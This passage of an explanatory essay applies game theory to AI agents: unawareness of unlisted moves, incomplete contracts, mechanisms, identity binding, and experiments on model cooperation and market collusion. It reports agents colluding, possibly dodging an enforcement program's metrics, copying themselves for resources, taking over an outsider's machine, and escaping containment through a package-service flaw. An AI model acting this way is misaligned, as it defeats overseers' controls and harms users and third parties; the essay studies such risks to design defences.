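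When the stakes are low, researchers can give agents' moves real consequences. Only one of the four markets in Project Deal led to a real exchange of goods, and Anthropic didn't reveal which until the end. Economists use the same method with people, paying them for one round chosen at random so they have a reason to take every round seriously. An agent that knows one run in four is real can't assume any run is harmless. Researchers can use this method with ping-pong balls and old bicycles, but not with malicious software, because the real run would harm somebody.

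## Can rules hold when agents can make moves nobody listed?

The organisers of the cybersecurity exercises had in mind only moves against a fictional company, which did not include taking over an outsider's machine. In a standard game, every player and every move is specified before play begins. An agent that writes and runs code can upset this by finding a move nobody thought of, changing the rules (for instance, by altering the program that keeps score), or adding players by copying itself.

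Trivedi and colleagues imagine such a move on a Friday evening in 2027. Competing reservation agents learn to make phantom bookings to get more tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't get dinner even though fully booked restaurants have empty tables.

Game theorists can model a rule change they foresee, such as Amazon's decision to block shopping agents, as an earlier move in the game. This fails if a player or the theorist has never thought of the change.

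### A listing that changes after the sale

A buyer who is unsure whether a seller will cheat can assign a probability to it, and game theorists have had standard techniques for handling such uncertainty since John Harsanyi's work in the 1960s. These techniques assume that every player has thought of every possible move. *Unawareness* means not having thought of a move, so a buyer who is unaware that the seller could cheat can't assign a probability to that move.

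Suppose a buyer's agent is shopping for a new laptop. It can order from a trusted shop or from a cheaper seller on a marketplace. If the seller sends nothing, the marketplace refunds the buyer and fines the seller. But the seller's agent can change the listing from "new" to "refurbished" after the order and send a refurbished laptop. The marketplace then compares the parcel with the current listing, so it refuses a refund.

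| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders from the trusted shop | Does nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Orders from the seller | Sends a new laptop | 3 | 2 |
| Orders from the seller | Sends nothing | 0 | −1 |
| Orders from the seller | Edits the listing | −2 | 4 |

A buyer's agent that has never thought of editing sees only the first three rows. It expects the seller to send a new laptop, so it orders one and ends up with −2. Once it thinks of the edit, it expects the seller to make it, so it goes to the trusted shop instead. The predicted outcome changes from −2 for the buyer and 4 for the seller to 1 and 0, although the seller's possible moves haven't changed.

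The buyer's awareness also affects whether the seller would agree to let the marketplace lock listings at the time of sale. A seller facing unaware buyers would refuse, because it earns 4 by editing and 2 by selling honestly, while one facing aware buyers would accept, because it otherwise earns nothing.

*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) extends Nash equilibrium to such cases. The paper describes the game as each player sees it, and gives each player one strategy for every version that player might think is the real game. In a *generalized Nash equilibrium*, each of these strategies is a best response in its own version. The unaware buyer's order is a best response in the three-row game, and the seller's edit is a best response in the four-row game. Unlike a player in an ordinary equilibrium, the buyer would change its strategy if it knew what the seller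 was going to do, but it can't conceive of that move.

Halpern and Rêgo prove that every game of this kind has such an equilibrium. They join all the versions of the game into one large ordinary game, in which each player counts as a separate player for each version they might believe in.

Players may also be unsure which moves others have thought of. Suppose the buyer's agent knows about editing but thinks there is a probability p that the seller's agent doesn't. Ordering from the seller is then worth 3p − 2(1 − p), which is more than the trusted shop's 1 if p is above 0.6. In Halpern and Rêgo's example, the move that might be missed benefits both players. The first player can take a safe option that gives each of them 1, or let the second player move. The second player's obvious move gives the first player 0 and the second 2, while a less obvious move gives them 2 and 3. If the first player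 thinks the second has probably missed the better move, it takes the safe option. Both then get 1, even if both knew about the better move.

Using a hidden move may reveal it. If one edited listing made all buyers aware of the move, the seller's agent would earn 4 once and nothing afterwards, instead of 2 from each honest sale. It should edit only if it expects fewer than two sales in total.

*Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2012) also models players who are aware of different moves. It examines which strategies a player could choose after reasoning about what the others might sensibly do, rather than relying on equilibrium. This weaker standard seems well suited to a newly discovered move, since nobody has yet learned how others respond to it. *Conditional dominance in games with unawareness* (Schipper, 2023) describes the model as an ordered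 set of games. What a player has observed determines both where in a game the player might be and which games the player can think about.

### What the modeller has missed

A buyer may suspect that the seller has a move the buyer can't identify. Halpern and Rêgo represent this with a *virtual move*, a placeholder in the buyer's model of the game, followed by the buyer's guess about the outcome. They compare this to how a chess program looks a few moves ahead and then estimates how good the position is.

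Suppose the buyer's agent sees the first three rows and puts the chance of an unknown trick at 30%. If it guesses that the trick would leave it with −3, ordering from the seller is worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.2, so it orders. If it guesses −5, ordering is worth 0.6, so it goes to the trusted shop. The agent can use the theory to work out what follows from each guess, but not to choose between them. A chess program, by contrast, can test its estimates on millions of finished games.

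A deeper limit is that Halpern and Rêgo assume the modeller knows every possible move, so the modeller's own version of the game, which their theory also includes, has no virtual moves. The theory can therefore explain what happens when a buyer misses a move that the marketplace's developer has thought of. If the developer has missed it too, nobody is analysing the real game. The developer can add virtual moves as a player would, but then has to guess their payoffs.

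Copying is a further problem. Halpern and Rêgo say their approach could include virtual players, but they leave them out for simplicity.

### Contracts with gaps

Lawyers and economists have long dealt with *incomplete contracts*, agreements that don't cover everything that might happen. An instruction to an agent usually has gaps too, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield connected the two subjects in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (2026), Huang, Tharas and colleagues apply the idea to groups of agents, and describe the 2019 paper as its closest earlier use in AI. They argue that *mechanism design*, the part of game theory that looks for rules under which self-interested players produce good results, can't succeed on its own.

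Suppose a shop hires a courier's agent. Delivering on Friday is worth 10 when the roads are dry and −20 when they are icy, which happens one week in ten. Delivering on Saturday is always worth 6. The contract can't mention ice, because nobody can prove afterwards which roads were icy. A rule of always delivering on Friday is worth 7 on average and a rule of always delivering on Saturday is worth 6, but choosing the day by the weather would be worth 9.6 on average.

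A gap in the contract does not by itself cause a loss, though. The shop could pay the same for either day and let the courier decide. A courier with no preference between the days would have no reason to choose badly, so choosing by the weather would be an equilibrium. The loss returns if the courier wants Saturday free for another job and the contract can't measure what that job is worth.

The theorem excludes contracts like the first one by assumption. Huang and colleagues assume that under every available mechanism, there is an above-zero probability that no socially best outcome is a Nash equilibrium. It follows almost immediately that self-interested agents fall short of the best result on average, even if they always reach the best equilibrium available. They acknowledge that the assumption fails if contracts can cover everything, which they consider unrealistic, or if unlimited payments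 can depend on the right outcome.

The theorem applies only when the rules can't make the best outcome an equilibrium, so anyone who uses it to argue that a particular set of rules must fail has to show this first. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) leaves this condition out and cites the theorem as proof of a stronger claim, that no mechanism can close the gap under incomplete contracts.

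Huang and colleagues also tested the idea on five language models. In one game, based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent chose whether to cooperate and how much effort to make. Contracts could cover cooperation but not effort. Some agents had instructions to maximise their own payoff, some to maximise the group's total, and some had neither instruction. The table shows how often the agents reached the best joint outcome.

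| Agent's instruction | No contract | Contract without enforcement | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| Neither | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Maximise the group's total | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

Under enforced contracts, the selfish agents cooperated 82% of the time but often made little effort. When there was no hidden effort, the difference between selfish and group-minded agents under enforced contracts shrank from 60 percentage points to 16, which could have been chance. This fits the theory. The near-perfect scores in the last row are less informative because these agents had instructions to pursue the same total that the experiment measured.

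In a second game, agents shared a fishing pond and wrote their own contracts. Enforcing the contracts didn't raise their total catch, partly because the agents set limits lower than necessary. When a limit was provably wasteful, they renegotiated it in only 12% of rounds.

Huang and colleagues point out that a single selfish agent can exploit agents made to care about the group, and may cause cooperation to collapse. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* adds that cooperative instructions help only when developers and users choose to give them. Agents would therefore need some way to verify who they are dealing with.

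### Changing the game instead of the agents

Graber argues that changing the agents requires developers to know or control what the agents will want, which is especially hard in a large population. Changing the game can work without that knowledge, for example by keeping records that no agent can alter.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) illustrate the two approaches with road safety, where driver training changes the drivers and traffic lights change the roads. They propose systems outside the agents to establish who is behind an action, shape how agents deal with each other, and detect and repair harm.

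The most direct way to keep an agent from gaining by copying itself is to identify who is behind it. Suppose a platform divides 100 hours of free computing time equally among five agents, so each gets 20. If one agent registers five copies of itself, it holds six of the ten accounts and gets 60 hours, while the others get 10 each. Chan and colleagues propose *identity binding*, which links an agent to a person or company. If the platform divides the time among those people and companies instead of among accounts, registering copies gains an agent nothing. The link doesn't have to be public. For instance, a trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only for legal action.

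Each running instance of an agent could have its own ID, with certificates stating, for example, which tools it may use. Two instances of the same model may have different users and behave differently, so a certificate for the model alone wouldn't be enough. IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them. By contrast, a system for undoing an agent's actions is useful even to a company that adopts it alone, and it doesn't require anyone to predict the mistake. Chan and colleagues also list commitment devices, which will matter most once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements.

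Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, propose changing the game earlier, when people choose which agents to deploy. In their example, two companies' agents negotiate a contract. Each company can use a strong or a cheap model, and the second can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices. In the only equilibrium, both use cheap models, the second uses the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, both still use cheap models, but the first company's payoff rises to 4.62 and the second's falls slightly to 3.85, so the total rises from 7.80 to 8.47.

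A promised payment can work without ever being made. Suppose two companies must choose between ordinary language and a structured format for their agents' messages. If both choose language, the first gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose the structured format, those payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, each gets −2. A platform then promises 8 to any company that chooses language while the other doesn't. That company would get 6 instead of −2, so language becomes the better choice for each company whatever the other does. Both choose it, and the platform pays nothing. Alternatively, the platform could flip a coin to pick a format and recommend it to both companies. If one follows the recommendation, the other does best to follow it too, and each gets 4 on average.

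A *mediator* in the stricter sense acts for the players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two traders could let a trusted program post their parcels. The program cooperates if both traders use it, and defects if only one does. It is an equilibrium for both to use it, for the same reason that it is an equilibrium for both to submit the exact-copy program. *CoopEval* (2026) tests language models in games modified with mechanisms, including mediation, and proves that each mechanism it studies lets rational players improve on equilibria of the original game.

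All of these methods need somebody to run them. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that open-source and decentralised systems often have no authority that can enforce payments, and that bans may hold back useful tools or encourage workarounds. The platform also can't ban a tool it doesn't know about.

### Rules that exist only in the prompt

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to such mechanisms in stories about AI risk. They started with 1,612 risks from an MIT database. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 judged that 604 involved strategic choices by several parties, matched these with six simple games, and wrote a scenario for each match. After filtering, 1,535 scenarios remained. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same decision. Two people who read a sample of 30 scenarios agreed on the type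 of game in 26 of them.

Fifteen models played both sides of each scenario. On average, they made the socially best choice 61% of the time.

| Game | Socially best choices |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 47% |
| Battle of the Sexes (both want to match but prefer different options) | 47% |
| Stag Hunt | 57% |
| Chicken | 77% |
| Coordination (both want to match) | 80% |
| No Conflict | 100% |

Averages for single models ranged from 33% for Qwen3 30B to 87% for Claude Opus 4.5, and more capable models were not consistently better. Pairs of different models scored about 6 percentage points lower than models paired with themselves.

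The way the games were presented strongly affected the models' choices. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the share of best choices by 10.6 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the Prisoner's Dilemma and left only the payoffs, the models chose the Nash equilibrium about 91% of the time. Similarly, the Cooperative AI Foundation reports that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas without a mechanism to support cooperation.

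Cobben and colleagues then tested six models on the scenarios with five added mechanisms: messages before the choice, binding contracts, contracts with penalties, side payments, and a mediator that privately recommends an action to each side. Without any mechanism, these models made the best choice 62% of the time. All five mechanisms helped on average, with gains from 0.03 for contracts to 0.31 for the mediator on a scale from 0 to 1. The gains also varied by model, from 0.04 for GPT-5 Mini to 0.31 for DeepSeek V3.2.

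However, these mechanisms existed only as text in the prompt. Nobody collected a penalty or made a payment, so the results show how models respond to a description of an institution. The mediator's success is hard to explain by incentives, because a recommendation to cooperate gives a selfish player in a Prisoner's Dilemma no reason to do so. The models may have followed the recommendation because it came from a trusted party. One of the four prompt styles also had a heavy moral tone, which could have had its own effect.

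In Chicken, some mechanisms made things worse. Both sides went straight in 6% of cases without a mechanism, but in 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. Models often went straight when told that the other side would swerve. A contract that bound both sides to swerve would have made that impossible, but the contract in the prompt worked as a forecast of the other side's move, which each side tried to exploit.

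### Fines against prohibitions

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares a written rule with an enforced one. In its simulated market, two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much to make of each of two products. The firms could collude by dividing the market, so that each mostly made one product and faced little competition. The researchers paired three models with themselves and with each other, and ran 90 markets under each set of rules.

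In the first set, the agents had no rule against collusion. In the second, their prompts banned it. In the third, a simple program monitored the public market data and penalized signs of collusion. The penalties started with a warning, then rose to fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally to suspension from the market. Firms that changed their behavior could return to good standing.

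| Rules | Markets with severe collusion | Average severity (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 3.10 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Enforced penalties | 5.6% | 1.82 |

The ban made no reliable difference, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings. In theory, a penalty deters a firm if

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the chance of a penalty, S is its expected size and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earns an extra 100 and the program catches half of it, the expected penalty has to be at least 200. The agents didn't simply do this calculation and obey, since 81 of the 90 enforced markets had at least one warning or penalty, and there were 427 fines in all.

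The experiment may exaggerate the effect of enforcement for two reasons. The program based its penalties partly on market concentration and specialisation, the same two measures that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used to score collusion. Firms could therefore have improved their scores by avoiding whatever triggered a fine while still limiting competition in some other way. Agents in the enforced markets also received a notice about their status every round, whereas the ban was a fixed text, so the notices may explain part of the difference.

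Even so, the contrast with the mediator's gain of 0.31 is large, most likely because the agents had different goals. The firms in the market were told to maximise profit and could see that collusion was profitable. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, contracts without enforcement worked for 89% of agents with no particular instruction but only 10% of those told to maximise their own payoff. A rule that exists only as text seems to guide agents that have no strong reason to break it.

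None of these experiments tested enforcement against moves that nobody had listed. The firms could only choose quantities, so they couldn't register a third company or tamper with the program that fined them.

A rule can cover unlisted moves if it doesn't depend on naming them. A marketplace that bans changing "new" to "refurbished" stops one trick, but the seller's agent may find another, such as replacing the photograph. If the marketplace instead saves a copy of the whole listing when the buyer orders and judges every dispute by that copy, it doesn't matter how the seller's agent alters the page afterwards. The $100 limit in the earlier payment software example works the same way.

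But the agent must not be able to change the saved copy or the payment software. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a flaw in part of the system meant to contain them, the service that supplied their software packages.
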